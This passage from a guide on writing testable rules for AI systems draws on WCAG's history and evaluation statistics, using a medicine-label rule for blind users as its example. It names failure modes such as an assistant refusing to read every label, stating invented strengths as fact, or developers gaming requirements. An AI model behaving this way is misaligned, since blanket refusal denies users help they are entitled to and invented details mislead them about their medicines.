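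Several of the new ideas came from professional routine, such as telling users early that the conversation is not confidential. The study had no groups of clients or patients, who might have described, for example, what it is like to face a string of questions before getting any help.

PolicyPad could also suggest a rule after a group had corrected one of the model's answers. This helps people who recognise a good answer but struggle to phrase a rule. However, the groups accepted every suggestion, and one participant admitted doing so even when a suggestion wasn't quite right, so a model's wording needs the same checking as an expert's.

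A community can do a basic version of this without special software by pasting its draft rule into a chatbot's custom instructions and testing the chatbot on the community's incidents. The responses show roughly how a model would behave if it obeyed the rule.

### Finding out what people disagree about

Two people can reject the same draft for different reasons. One might think the assistant should never guess a dose, while the other would accept a guess but finds the wording unclear. Clearer wording will satisfy only the second person.

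*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that separates the two kinds of dispute. Members describe a concrete case and vote on whether it should be allowed, regardless of the current rule. They also label whether the current rule would allow it. If most members would allow something that the rule forbids, the site suggests editing the rule. If members are split over the case itself, they have to discuss it, because rewording the rule won't settle their disagreement.

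The researchers tried this with 68 students in two university classes, who wrote rules for their own use of AI in coursework, not for a model's behaviour. One early draft allowed students to brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas ultimately came from them. Another student added a case that the draft would forbid but most classmates thought was fine, and somebody rewrote the rule to allow it.

Half of each class used the full site, and the other half used a version without the tools for cases. In the groups with cases, 22 of 30 rules won clear majority support, compared with 14 of 50 in the groups without them. Outside students who rated both sets saw no significant difference in quality. Some found the case-based rules clearer, and others thought they had too much detail to keep track of. Working from cases seems to help a group write rules that it supports, but the rules may not look any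 better to outsiders.

People also hide their disagreements. In the *PolicyPad* sessions, participants rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness. PolicyCraft hides others' votes on a case until a member has voted, and it keeps the final vote on each rule anonymous. Any group can do something similar by collecting written answers before the discussion starts.

### One rule, a setting or a minority note

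Members will still disagree on some points. A single rule for everyone makes sense where members agree on the harm, or where one person's choice would endanger someone else. Members who disagree about whether an assistant should guess can still agree that it must never present a guess as something it has read.

A user setting works better where needs differ and one person's choice leaves others unaffected. Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, give the example of a disabled person who speaks through a device and may want a voice that sounds audibly disabled, which a requirement for "natural" speech would treat as a defect. They suggest judging expressive speech against success criteria that the user defines. Blind users could likewise choose between a clearly marked estimate of a dose and no estimate. However, someone still has to pick the default,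 which many people will never change, and a setting is useless to a blind person who cannot reach it with a screen reader.

Where the product can behave in only one way, the losing side should at least get a minority note that records the disputed case, the alternative rule, the reasons for it and who supported it. In a related proposal, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that evaluators from the community settle disagreements and write down their reasons, so that an outside majority does not decide alone.

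Johnson and colleagues simply dropped the criteria that their participants disputed. Blind participants disagreed about whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was a proper representation, so the rubric does not mention it. The researchers acknowledge that leaving out disputed points can reproduce the dominant view. In Britain, red bands on a white cane show that its user is deaf as well as blind, so this detail may matter a great deal to deafblind people even if most cane users could ignore it. Recording the disagreement in a minority note would have kept the question open.

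### Who may speak for the group

Not every community has an organisation that can answer for it. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building collections of dialect data, points out that some dialects have organised advocacy groups, while for others researchers have to find representative speakers through fieldwork. This affects how much authority the draft requirements have, because members of an organisation can usually vote out a leader who misrepresents them, but a community has no such power over a speaker whom a researcher picked.

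Small groups can also end up deciding for large ones. In the *Botender* trial, six members wrote the bot's rules for a student community of 429. That is probably harmless for a bot that answers questions about hackathons but would be a poor basis for a rule about medicines. Johnson and colleagues were careful to treat their participants as experts on their own lives, not as representatives of everyone who shares their identity.

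A draft should describe its authors accurately, for example as "ten blind adults in the UK", so that readers can judge how much weight to give it. If it claims to speak for "the blind community", the first blind person who disagrees may reject the whole document. It also helps to say who was missing, such as deafblind people or people who have recently lost their sight.

### When people want the system not to listen

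Developers usually treat better speech recognition as progress, but some communities would prefer a system not to recognise or record certain speech, because of cultural protocol, privacy or fear of surveillance. Cunningham and colleagues call this "productive non-recognition". They note that people with a history of being monitored by states or companies may reject a speech system even when it is accurate.

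Members should report as incidents both the system's errors and the things it did correctly but should not have done at all. For example, a perfect transcript of a ceremony that outsiders should not hear is a failure, but a group that collects only errors will overlook it.

Rules that require a system to ignore a certain kind of speech are awkward to write, because the system first has to detect that speech, which means listening to it and perhaps training on recordings of it. It may be safer to base the rule on the occasion, for example by banning recording during a ceremony unless the people responsible for it give permission. A user setting won't solve the problem, because one person who switches recording on also records everyone else in the room.

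The same caution applies to the group's own evidence. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* recommends limiting access to dialect data where safety, privacy or cultural sensitivity requires it, and documenting the reasons. Similarly, a community could publish a rule but keep the incidents that prompted it private.

### Who writes the rule, and who checks it

In the *PolicyCraft* and *Botender* trials, the people who would live with the rules wrote them. Alternatively, the community can set the aim and experts can work out the rule. The fullest trial of this approach is *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to chatbot answers about mental health.

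The researchers argued that lay people's judgments of an answer mix up what they want with what they expect to work. Someone may want a person in crisis to survive but, lacking medical knowledge, prefer an answer that makes things worse. So the researchers asked the public only for their aims.

About 300 American adults discussed the subject online and submitted more than 1,000 statements about good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. Around ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted how the rest would have voted. The researchers then scored each statement by its support in the demographic group that liked it least:

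score = lowest share of agreement in any group

If 90% of younger adults agreed with a statement but only 55% of older adults did, the statement scored 55%. GPT-4 turned the statements that scored above about 50% into draft aims, and seven mental-health professionals edited the drafts. About 300 people then voted on the edited aims. An aim was kept if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group. Between 96% and 98% of voters supported the final sets of aims.

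The professionals, again with some help from GPT-4, wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each of three kinds of question, from general information to emergencies. They also judged whether each rule would help or hinder each aim. One aim was to keep users from forming a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health, and a matching rule forbade telling them that a recommendation "will" improve their symptoms. To check the rules, the researchers had a model use them to score 65 chatbot answers, and its scores closely matched the professionals' judgments of how well the answers served the aims. This suggests that the rules captured how professionals understood the aims, but it doesn't show whether the public would have accepted the rules.

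The second public vote could show whether people's statements had been badly translated into aims, but the researchers describe no vote on the rules. They note that an earlier project put a complete mental health policy to the public and won 76% support. They suspect that aims get more support because people can agree on them without agreeing on what will work. That is plausible, but it also means that near-unanimous support for an aim is weak evidence of support for any particular rule.

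The groups that had to agree also did not include people with experience of mental illness. The researchers had divided the public by age, religion, party and similar traits. A community could adapt the method by making itself one of the groups, so that no aim could pass without its support, and by recruiting enough extra members to measure that support reliably.

Experts also disagree about how to turn experience into requirements. One of the *Chain of Alignment* rules for high-risk conversations calls for enough detail that the user can act on a recommendation immediately. A group of mental-health professionals in the *PolicyPad* study wanted crisis contacts given briefly, with little other text. Both could be right in different circumstances, but people who have been in a crisis could help choose between them.

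A community that writes its own rules keeps control of such choices but may ask for something a model cannot do, or miss a side effect that an engineer would have spotted. Its draft may also be untidy. In the *PolicyCraft* trial, the instructors had to merge the students' overlapping rules before returning them for comment. If experts write the draft, it will probably be tidier and more practical, but they can leave out details that seem minor to them and reduce an aim to whatever is easiest to measure.

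Asking members whether they like the final text is a poor check under either arrangement. Suppose a group wants to prevent blind people from acting on a dose that the assistant could not read. An expert turns this into a rule that the assistant must decline all questions about doses, even when it can read the dose, and refer the user to a pharmacist. The rule sounds responsible and achieves the group's aim, so members who only read it might well approve it.

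A better check is to ask members what they want to happen in each of a set of cases, and then what the rule requires. With a blurred label, the two answers match closely enough. With a perfectly sharp label, members want to hear the dose but the rule requires a refusal, so the translation is wrong and the group can send it back with the case attached. OpenAI's collective alignment study had no such check. The group should repeat the check whenever someone edits the text, because changing "must" to "should" can undo months of work.

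## Writing a criterion that can be tested

A group can agree on every word of a draft and still argue about whether a particular answer breaks it. W3C had this problem with the first version of WCAG, from 1999. That version had 14 guidelines and 65 "checkpoints" for websites to satisfy, according to Last Call Media's *A brief history of WCAG*, and some of the checkpoints were open to interpretation.

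### From checkpoints to success criteria

W3C's *List of Checkpoints for Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (1999) required colour combinations to "provide sufficient contrast" for someone with a colour deficit or a black-and-white screen. Its highest-priority checkpoints included "Use the clearest and simplest language appropriate for a site's content." Few people would object to either aim, but if two designers disagreed about whether pale grey text had sufficient contrast, neither could prove the other wrong.

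Other checkpoints were clear but depended on somebody else's software. Designers had to avoid making the screen flicker "until user agents allow users to control flickering" (user agents are browsers and similar programs). A tester couldn't tell from the page alone whether the requirement still applied.

Gian Sampson-Wild, who joined the working group in 2000 and left in 2006, describes what happened next in List Apart's *Testability Costs Too Much*. Critics had complained that people were ignoring some checkpoints because they were too vague, and the group responded by making its requirements testable. W3C's *Requirements for WCAG 2.0 Checklists and Techniques* (2005) allows two ways to qualify:

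- Machine testable: a known algorithm can decide, with complete reliability, whether the page passes.
- Reliably human testable: the group believes that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would reach the same conclusion.

The 80% figure was a prediction, and the group did not have to confirm it with a trial. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, called the figure arbitrary in its response, *Testability in WCAG 2.0*, and objected that nobody could show whether a criterion had met it. A community drafting an AI rule can easily measure agreement by giving ten people the same twenty answers to judge and counting how often at least eight of them agree.

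Because the group could not find a testable version of the checkpoint on clear language, it turned the checkpoint into optional advice. People with cognitive disabilities lost the most from decisions like this.

WCAG 2.0 came out in December 2008, almost eight years after its first public draft. David MacDonald, a veteran of the working group, recalls in *What are WCAG Success Criteria?* that the 2006 draft alone drew 1,200 comments. His main advice to drafters is to describe the page rather than the user's experience, because a page's author cannot know who will visit. A criterion should state what is true of a page that passes, without telling the author how to meet it. "Sufficient contrast" therefore had to be defined by a measurement of two colours that anyone could make.

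### The parts of one criterion

The main sentence of success criterion 1.4.3 in W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0* (2008) requires text and images of text to have "a contrast ratio of at least 4.5:1". This sentence is normative, so a page must satisfy it to conform.

The exceptions are also normative. Large text needs a contrast ratio of only 3:1 because larger, thicker letters are easier to read at low contrast. Logos, disabled buttons, pure decoration and incidental text in photographs, such as a street sign, have no contrast requirement. W3C keeps these exceptions narrow. For example, a company cannot use its brand colours to justify faint body text, because the exception covers only the logo or brand name.

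W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, a separate document that adds no requirements, explains the 4.5:1 minimum. An older standard had set a minimum of 3:1 for people with ordinary sight. Research had found that people with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so W3C multiplied 3 by 1.5 to get 4.5. Because this reasoning is published, anyone who thinks the number is wrong can identify which step to dispute.

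W3C also publishes techniques for meeting the criterion. A designer can choose colours that reach the ratio, leave both text and background at the browser's defaults, or add a control that switches the page to higher-contrast colours. The techniques are informative too, so a designer who reaches 4.5:1 another way still passes. W3C also lists common mistakes that it counts as failures, such as setting the text colour but not the background colour. This can leave a user who has chosen a dark background with dark text.

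This separation is the main reason that the contrast criterion has hardly changed since 2008. The normative sentence mentions no programming language, browser or device. W3C's *Summary of Issues, Revisions, and Rationales for Changes to WCAG 2.0* (2007) explains that a criterion written for HTML would be impossible to satisfy in a PDF. When a new technology appears, W3C can write a new technique without changing the criterion, and a law that cites the criterion needs no amendment. W3C also replaced the "until user agents" clauses with a general condition that a page may rely on any technology that works with assistive technology and with browsers' accessibility features.

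Criterion 4.1.1, on parsing, concerned the inner workings of a page and did not last as well. It dealt with whether browsers and other software could interpret a page's code reliably. *What's new in WCAG 2.2* (Lauke, 2023) reports that the criterion was useful in 2008, but the HTML standard later changed to make browsers more consistent, and W3C removed the criterion in version 2.2. A rule about what the user of an AI system hears should last longer than one about how the model processes images, which could become obsolete in the same way as 4.1.1, and probably much sooner.

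### Two nearly identical greys

The contrast ratio compares the brightness of two colours:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 is that of the darker one. Relative luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white therefore has a contrast ratio of 1.05 / 0.05 = 21, the highest possible.

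Web designers write colours as codes. The greys #767676 and #777777 have values of 118 and 119 on a scale from 0 to 255. In a grey, the red, green and blue values are equal, so the luminance formula reduces to:

L = ((value / 255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

Colours very close to black use a simpler formula. Each channel of #767676 is 118 / 255, or 0.4627, which gives a luminance of 0.1812. White is the lighter colour, so L1 is 1 and the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2312. The same steps for #777777 give the second row of the table.

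| Grey on white | Value | Luminance | Contrast ratio | Result for ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #767676 | 118 | 0.1812 | 4.54 | Passes |
| #777777 | 119 | 0.1845 | 4.48 | Fails |

Hardly anyone could see the difference between a grey that just passes and one that just fails. But the threshold has to be set somewhere, and every designer can find out in advance whether a colour passes.

Even this formula left room for dispute. *WCAG reaches consensus on threshold colours*, by MacDonald, lists the results from eight contrast checkers for #777777. Three failed the colour, and five passed it because they rounded 4.48 up to 4.5. In October 2016, nearly eight years after the criterion was published, the working group ruled against rounding the ratio. An AI rule that permits a 1% failure rate likewise needs to specify whether a model with a 1.04% failure rate passes, which is much easier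 to decide before any company's product is at stake.

A precise rule can still be a poor one. WebAIM shows colours that almost exactly meet the 4.5:1 threshold and says that many people find some of them hard to read. Critics also dispute the formula.

### Where a person has to judge

Most AI requirements will resemble criterion 1.1.1 more than the contrast rule. Criterion 1.1.1 requires images and other non-text content to have "a text alternative that serves the equivalent purpose". A screen reader reads this text aloud to a blind user. Software can detect when an image has no text alternative, but a person has to judge whether the text serves the same purpose as the image.

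In her A List Apart article, Sampson-Wild doubted that people would agree often enough. Her example was a photograph under the heading "Business Migrants" on a website she had worked on about moving to Victoria, Australia. Some colleagues thought the image conveyed nothing and needed no description. Others suggested "Guys chatting at work". She recommended a sentence about the many opportunities for business migrants in the state. WebAIM shared her doubt and challenged readers to find any image for which eight out of ten experts would choose the same text.

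A reader who commented on WebAIM's response pointed out that this was the wrong test, because experts may write different descriptions and still accept one another's as equivalent. This answers much of the objection, but the colleagues who thought the photograph conveyed nothing might well have rejected any description of it.

Sampson-Wild quotes the working group's reply to her, recorded in January 2007, that the quality of a text alternative cannot be measured and that the requirement was only for one to be present. On that reading, a designer could label every picture "image" and pass. W3C has since closed this loophole with *Technique F30*, which counts placeholders such as "image" or "picture" as failures because nobody could use them in place of the picture. Graders may still disagree about a mediocre description, but they will agree about an obviously useless one. A published list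 of clear failures can therefore make a rule much easier to test, even if the rule contains a word like "equivalent".

Testing an AI system's answers about medicine labels divides the work in the same way. Software can search a reply for a number followed by "mg". A person, or a model that people have checked, has to decide whether "it looks like 200 mg" presents a guess as a fact. The grader should judge whether the reply meets the rule, not whether the grader would have worded it that way.

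### Three drafts of a medicine-label rule

The drafts below are invented. No standards body or developer has adopted them.

Draft 1: The assistant should take care with medicine labels.

MacDonald relays a checklist of drafting faults by Gregg Vanderheiden, one of the editors of WCAG 2.0. This draft has the most basic of those faults, because nobody can tell whether a developer has complied. A developer could add "please check with a pharmacist" to every reply and claim to have taken care, while the assistant went on inventing medicine strengths.

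Draft 2: When a sighted person could not read a medicine's name or strength from the photograph, the assistant says so and does not state a guess as fact.

With this wording, a disclaimer about pharmacists no longer excuses an invented strength. The draft also uses "strength" where people would usually say "dose". The strength is the amount of medicine in each tablet, such as 100 mg, while the dose might be two tablets. Testers would argue over which of these a rule about doses covered. The draft also allows the assistant to guess if it clearly marks the guess as one, since some blind users want a guess.

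However, an assistant that replies "I can't read this label" to every photograph, even the sharp ones, would pass Draft 2 but be useless to the people who asked for the rule.

Draft 3: When a sighted person could not read a medicine's name or strength from the photograph, the assistant says so and does not state a guess as fact. When a sighted person could read them, the assistant reads them out correctly and does not present them as a guess.

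The new sentence closes the refusal loophole. Its last few words also prevent an assistant from passing by adding "this is only a guess" to every answer. It would never state a guess as fact, but users could not tell from its warnings which labels to worry about.

A prohibition nearly always needs to be paired with a requirement like this one, because a system can obey most prohibitions by doing nothing. Suppose testers show two assistants 100 unreadable labels and 100 readable ones. One assistant always answers confidently, so it fails on all the unreadable labels and, if it reads well, on none of the readable ones. The other always refuses, so it fails on all the readable labels and none of the unreadable ones. Both have an overall failure rate of 50%, even though they fail in opposite ways, so the testers need to report the failure rates for readable and unreadable labels separately and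 set a limit for each.

W3C's 2005 requirements for its own tests similarly called for at least two test files for every testable statement, one that should pass and one that should fail. A checker that passes everything or fails everything will then get one of the two wrong.

Developers can also game requirements that tell them to do something. In 2007 the working group considered requiring every page on a site to have a unique title, which would help people who navigate by title. According to W3C's summary from that year, the group decided against this partly because authors might add a meaningless number to each title. It required only that titles be descriptive, and encouraged unique titles in its advice. Before a group adopts any wording, one member should play a developer who wants to comply with as little effort as possible, and describe the product that would result.

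### A template for AI behaviour

Even a precisely worded criterion leaves some decisions to the tester, such as which photographs to use and how many failures to allow. The group should make these decisions and write them down before anyone runs the test.

A testable criterion first has to specify what a tester will observe. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process in which evaluators collect people's concerns, turn each one into a named and defined property, and list the evidence that would show it. In its example of hiring software at a rail operator, the question of whether staff rely on the tool too much and lose their skills becomes the property "over-reliance". That property still can't be tested until someone chooses what evidence would show it.

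Holmes and colleagues also separate evidence visible in a model's output from evidence that appears only when people use the system. A blind user's complaint that "I can't trust it with my tablets" involves both. Testers can tell from the replies whether the assistant stated a strength it could not read, but they would have to follow people over time to find out whether anybody took the wrong tablets. The medicine-label rule covers only the replies and should not be presented as showing more.

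The template below has eight fields. Everything in the right-hand column is invented, including the numbers.

| Field | What to write | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What the user does and what the system receives | A user photographs a medicine and asks what it is or how strong it is. A detail is readable if at least four of five sighted people, working separately, read it correctly, and unreadable if at most one does. |
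| Required response | What every passing reply contains | The assistant correctly gives each readable detail and says which details it cannot read. |
| Forbidden response | What makes a reply fail, whatever else it contains | The assistant states an unreadable detail without saying that it is a guess, or presents a readable detail as a guess. |
| Exceptions | Cases that the rule does not cover | The user has already typed the missing detail, or an earlier photo in the conversation shows it. |
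| Test set | The cases that testers will use and where they come from | 400 photos taken by blind people: 200 with every detail readable and 200 with the name, the strength or both unreadable. |
| Permitted failure rate | The highest share of failing replies, with any rounding rule | 1% for photos with an unreadable detail and 5% for fully readable photos, each calculated separately and without rounding. |
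| Grader | Who judges the replies and how they settle disagreements | Two trained people judge separately, and a blind member of the group decides where they differ. |
| Model version and settings | Exactly what the testers tried | The named app and model version, on a stated date, with the settings that a new user gets. |

The required and forbidden responses are separate because a reply can contain both. "I can't read the strength. Take one 200 mg tablet" admits the problem but then gives a strength anyway. WCAG criteria usually need only describe a passing page, but a system has more opportunities to contradict itself in a conversation.

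The test set leaves out photographs that two or three of the five people can read, because they fit neither definition. That makes the verdicts more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases, so the group should publish how many photographs it discarded. A very capable model might also correctly read a label that none of the five people could, and the example criterion would count this as a failure unless the model called its reading a guess. Testers can avoid most of these disputes by using photographs that don't show the information at all, for instance because a thumb covers the strength or the camera cut it off.

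Exceptions need the closest scrutiny. One that let the assistant decline "medical questions" would look reasonable, but it would again allow a model that refuses to read any label. The exceptions in the example apply only when the user has already supplied the missing detail in some other way.

The failure rates should come with reasons, as the 4.5:1 ratio does. One way to choose a rate is to translate it into somebody's life. A person who photographs one unreadable label a week would, at a 1% failure rate, receive an invented strength about once every two years. Members may find that tolerable for a vitamin and unacceptable for a heart drug, in which case they need two rules or a lower limit. (A real test would also need enough photographs to measure such a small rate, and some allowance for graders' mistakes.)

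The group should decide which fields are normative, as W3C does. The situation, the two kinds of response and the exceptions clearly are normative. The failure rate should be too, because otherwise someone could severely weaken the rule by raising the rate from 1% to 20%, without changing the rule's wording. The photographs, the grading instructions and the model version belong in a separate document that the group can update as products and packaging change, provided that the new photographs are no easier than the old ones.

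The template does not specify how the developer must comply. The developer might train the model to express uncertainty, add software that checks whether the text is sharp, or have the app request another photograph. The group can publish methods that work, as W3C does with its techniques. If it required one of them, the rule would probably become obsolete when the method did.

### Keeping the rule readable

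Precision made WCAG harder to read. Because its criteria must work for every technology, they contain phrases such as "programmatically determined", which means that software can extract the information and present it in another form, such as speech. While drafting version 2.0, the working group also lowered its ambitions for ease of use. According to W3C's *Change Log for 4/21/06 WCAG 2.0 Requirements Document* (2006), it replaced the aim to "ensure that the deliverables are easy to use" with an aim to design them "with ease of use in mind". It dropped a commitment to build usability testing into its own development process, and said it would instead use results from tests of the Web Accessibility Initiative's redesigned website.

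A year later W3C admitted that it had not paid enough attention to readers in the draft it sent out for comment. It rewrote the whole draft, replaced terms such as "authored unit" and "parsed unambiguously", and produced a quick reference that listed practical techniques for each criterion. Its page on the contrast rule now opens with a short "In Brief" section that gives the goal, what to do and why it matters.

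The medicine-label rule could have a short version too:

If the app can't read the name or strength of your medicine, it must tell you. It must not present a guess as fact. If the label is clear, the app must read it to you correctly.

A blind person can remember this and notice when an app breaks it. A tester still needs the full template, and the two versions will sometimes seem to conflict, so the document should state that the full version takes precedence. It should also explain any word it uses in a special sense, as WCAG's glossary does. MacDonald recommends having speakers of other languages review the wording, because a phrase that is clear in English may lose its meaning in translation.

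A readability formula can help flag wording that is hard to understand. W3C's 2005 requirements capped its general techniques at ninth-grade English, roughly the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. But a formula only measures things like word and sentence length. People may well disagree about what "does not state a guess as fact" covers, even though every word in it is short.

It is better to try the rule out on the people it serves. A legally blind reader who commented on WebAIM's response complained that W3C's rules often made websites harder to use, and asked why blind people did not test the rules in real situations. WebAIM's Jared Smith replied that several blind people were working on WCAG 2.0, but conceded that their participation wasn't what it should be. The group can reuse the case-by-case check from its first draft here. Members who had no part in the drafting hear the short version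 once, through a screen reader if they use one, and then use it to judge a few sample replies.

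## Testing a model against the criterion

W3C predicted that at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on a verdict. *Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 2012) tested this by having 25 experienced evaluators independently audit the same four web pages against WCAG 2.0. Agreement averaged 70–75% and almost never reached 80%. The evaluators' error rate was about 29%.

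According to an unsigned summary of the study by Brajnik and colleagues, the "correct" verdict was whichever one most of the experienced evaluators chose. A lone evaluator who spotted a problem the others missed would therefore have been counted as wrong. The summary also reports that only 5 of the 61 criteria reached 80% agreement on all four pages.

Trained novices agreed with one another as often as the experienced evaluators did but made more errors, so agreement among graders does not guarantee that they are right.

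Students had similar trouble. In *Evaluating Conformance to WCAG 2.0*, Alonso, Fuertes and colleagues had 17 students on a one-week course check a page. About 80% of them agreed on only 9 of the 25 level A criteria. On a longer course, 14 students reached about 80% agreement on 17 criteria. The extra time may have helped, but the second group also checked a different page, which may have been easier.

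Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper wondered whether discussion would raise agreement. Brajnik, Vigo and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Group versus Individual Web Accessibility Evaluations*. They had 20 novices audit pages from the earlier study alone, then revise their verdicts in pairs. Agreement rose by about 10% and the ability to find real problems by 8%, but the pairs still missed 35% of the problems. In the earlier study, two novices working separately had together missed only 22%. The comparison is loose because the novices were different people, but some of them may have talked each other out of correct findings. People who grade an assistant's replies should therefore record their verdicts separately before discussing them, and the group should publish how often they disagreed.

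### What software can check

Software can measure contrast, but most criteria also require judging meaning. WebAIM (2019) estimated that automated tools could detect around 25% of possible WCAG failures. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of an airline's logo described only as a "red, white, and blue bird", which would pass an automated test but not a human review.

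AI systems can now make some of these judgments and operate a page. In *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) assigned an AI agent to each of 40 criteria, with instructions for that criterion and tools for pressing keys and opening menus. The agents found 67 (86%) of the 78 failures that professional auditors had reported on the pages in the main test, while axe-core, a rule-based checker, found 36%. However, only 56% of the agents' findings matched the auditors' reports, compared with 90% of axe-core's. Some of the unmatched findings may be real problems, because the auditors had not listed every failure on every page.

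The system in *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues, 2026) raised far fewer false alarms. On 197 cases from real pages, it found 79% of the failures that experts had identified, and 93% of its findings were correct. The researchers also examined why older AI checkers did worse, and found that most missed failures came from incomplete instructions or missing evidence, and few from the model's mistakes. On a separate set of cases, better instructions alone raised the share of failures found from 31% to 64%.

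Zhong and colleagues found that swapping the model inside one existing checker changed its share of false alarms by as much as 26.5 percentage points. Anyone who uses a model as a grader should name the exact version and check it again after any change.

### How many photographs a 1% limit needs

Because a model's answers vary, testers must estimate its failure rate from a sample. Web evaluators also use samples. W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* describes how to evaluate a representative sample of a digital product. Mishra and colleagues note that the methodology distinguishes this kind of evaluation from a claim about a whole website.

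The medicine-label criterion permits failing replies to 1% of photographs with an unreadable detail. Suppose that a model's true failure rate is exactly 1%. It has a 99% chance of passing on any one photograph, and a chance of 0.99^n of passing on all of n independent photographs. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs enough photographs to make a lucky clean run no more than 5% likely:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07

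The model must therefore pass on 299 photographs without a single failure. If the rule for the test allows one failure, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest number of photographs that satisfies this is 473. The invented template had only 200 photographs with unreadable details, which is too few because even a perfect score on 200 is compatible with a failure rate of almost 1.5%. The 5% limit for readable labels is much easier to test, since 59 photographs without a failure are enough.

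A small test is also hard on good models. The table gives the chance that a model passes each version of the test.

| Test | True failure rate 1% | True failure rate 0.5% | True failure rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 photographs, no failures allowed | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 photographs, one failure allowed | 5% | 32% | 92% |

A developer whose model fails half as often as the rule permits would still fail the test most of the time. The developer could fairly ask for a larger test that allows more failures.

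Failing the test does not prove that a model breaks the 1% limit, either. A model exactly at the limit will produce about three failures in 299 photographs on average, and sometimes five or six. It will produce seven or more less than 5% of the time, so the tester needs at least seven failures to conclude that a model breaks the limit. With one to six failures, the test doesn't show whether the model complies.

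The group should decide in advance who has the burden of proof when the result is inconclusive. A public buyer can reasonably require the developer to prove compliance, so a single failure in 299 would rule out a sale. A regulator that wants to impose a fine will probably have to prove the breach, which would take seven failures. Both could use the same photographs and 1% limit.

### Ten answers to one photograph

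Collecting 30 photographs and asking about each one ten times saves effort, but the 300 answers are not 300 independent trials. If a thumb covers the strength on a box, the model will probably respond the same way all ten times, whether it guesses or reports that it can't see the strength. The repeats therefore give a lot of information about those 30 photographs but very little about the next one a user takes.

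Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, applies to AI tests:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per photograph − 1)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same photograph, ranging from 0, where repeats are as informative as new photographs, to 1, where they add nothing. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and the 300 answers are equivalent to about 300 / 5.5 = 55 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 30. A run with no failures on 30 independent photographs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, well above 1%.

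A tester who sees no failures cannot estimate ρ, because the results do not vary. The usual error-bar formula then gives a margin of zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on such formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points. Asking once about each of 299 different photographs is safer.

Different photographs can be related too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes related test questions, such as several about one passage of text or one translated into many languages. Five photographs of the same box, or fifty from one person's kitchen, are related in a similar way. The group should collect photographs from many people, and count the people and packages as well as the photographs.

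Repeated answers still show how consistent a model is. A blind user who hears the same invented strength three times may take it as confirmation, whereas different answers would at least be a warning.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1% and another model grades its replies. The grader catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good replies. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good replies. The reported failure rate is therefore 278 / 10,000, or 2.78%, nearly three times the true rate. About seven in ten of the flagged replies are false alarms.

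Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. They write it in terms of correct answers. For failures it becomes:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

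People have to measure the two error rates, and the affected community is well placed to do it. Members judge a sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. Blind members can do this if given a note of what sighted people could read in each photograph, because they are judging whether a reply presented a guess as fact. Suppose they find 100 failures and 500 good replies. If the grader flagged 80 of the failures, its catch rate is 80%. If it flagged 10 of the good replies, its false-alarm rate is 2%.

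This model would produce about six failures in 600 replies, so a random sample would need roughly 10,000 replies to contain 100 failures. Members have to look for failures elsewhere, for instance in replies from a weaker assistant. Lee and colleagues allow for deliberately unequal numbers of good and bad replies, and suggest starting with about ten of each to see which kind needs more.

The correction is imprecise because ten false alarms in 500 replies are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. Across that range, the corrected failure rate runs from zero to about 2.3%, so it cannot show whether a model meets a 1% limit. For a test of this size, it is simpler for people to read all 299 replies, though they will miss some failures too. If they miss one in five but raise no false alarms, a clean result must cover 373 photographs instead of 299.

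Model graders are more useful for larger tests, in which people can check every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest. But the group cannot safely reuse one measurement of a grader's error rates for every product. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the denominator of the correction formula, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader's value was 0.38 for answers from one model but only 0.09 for answers from another. Fiedler also found a case where reusing the error rates reversed the result, so that the worse model appeared with confidence to be the better one.

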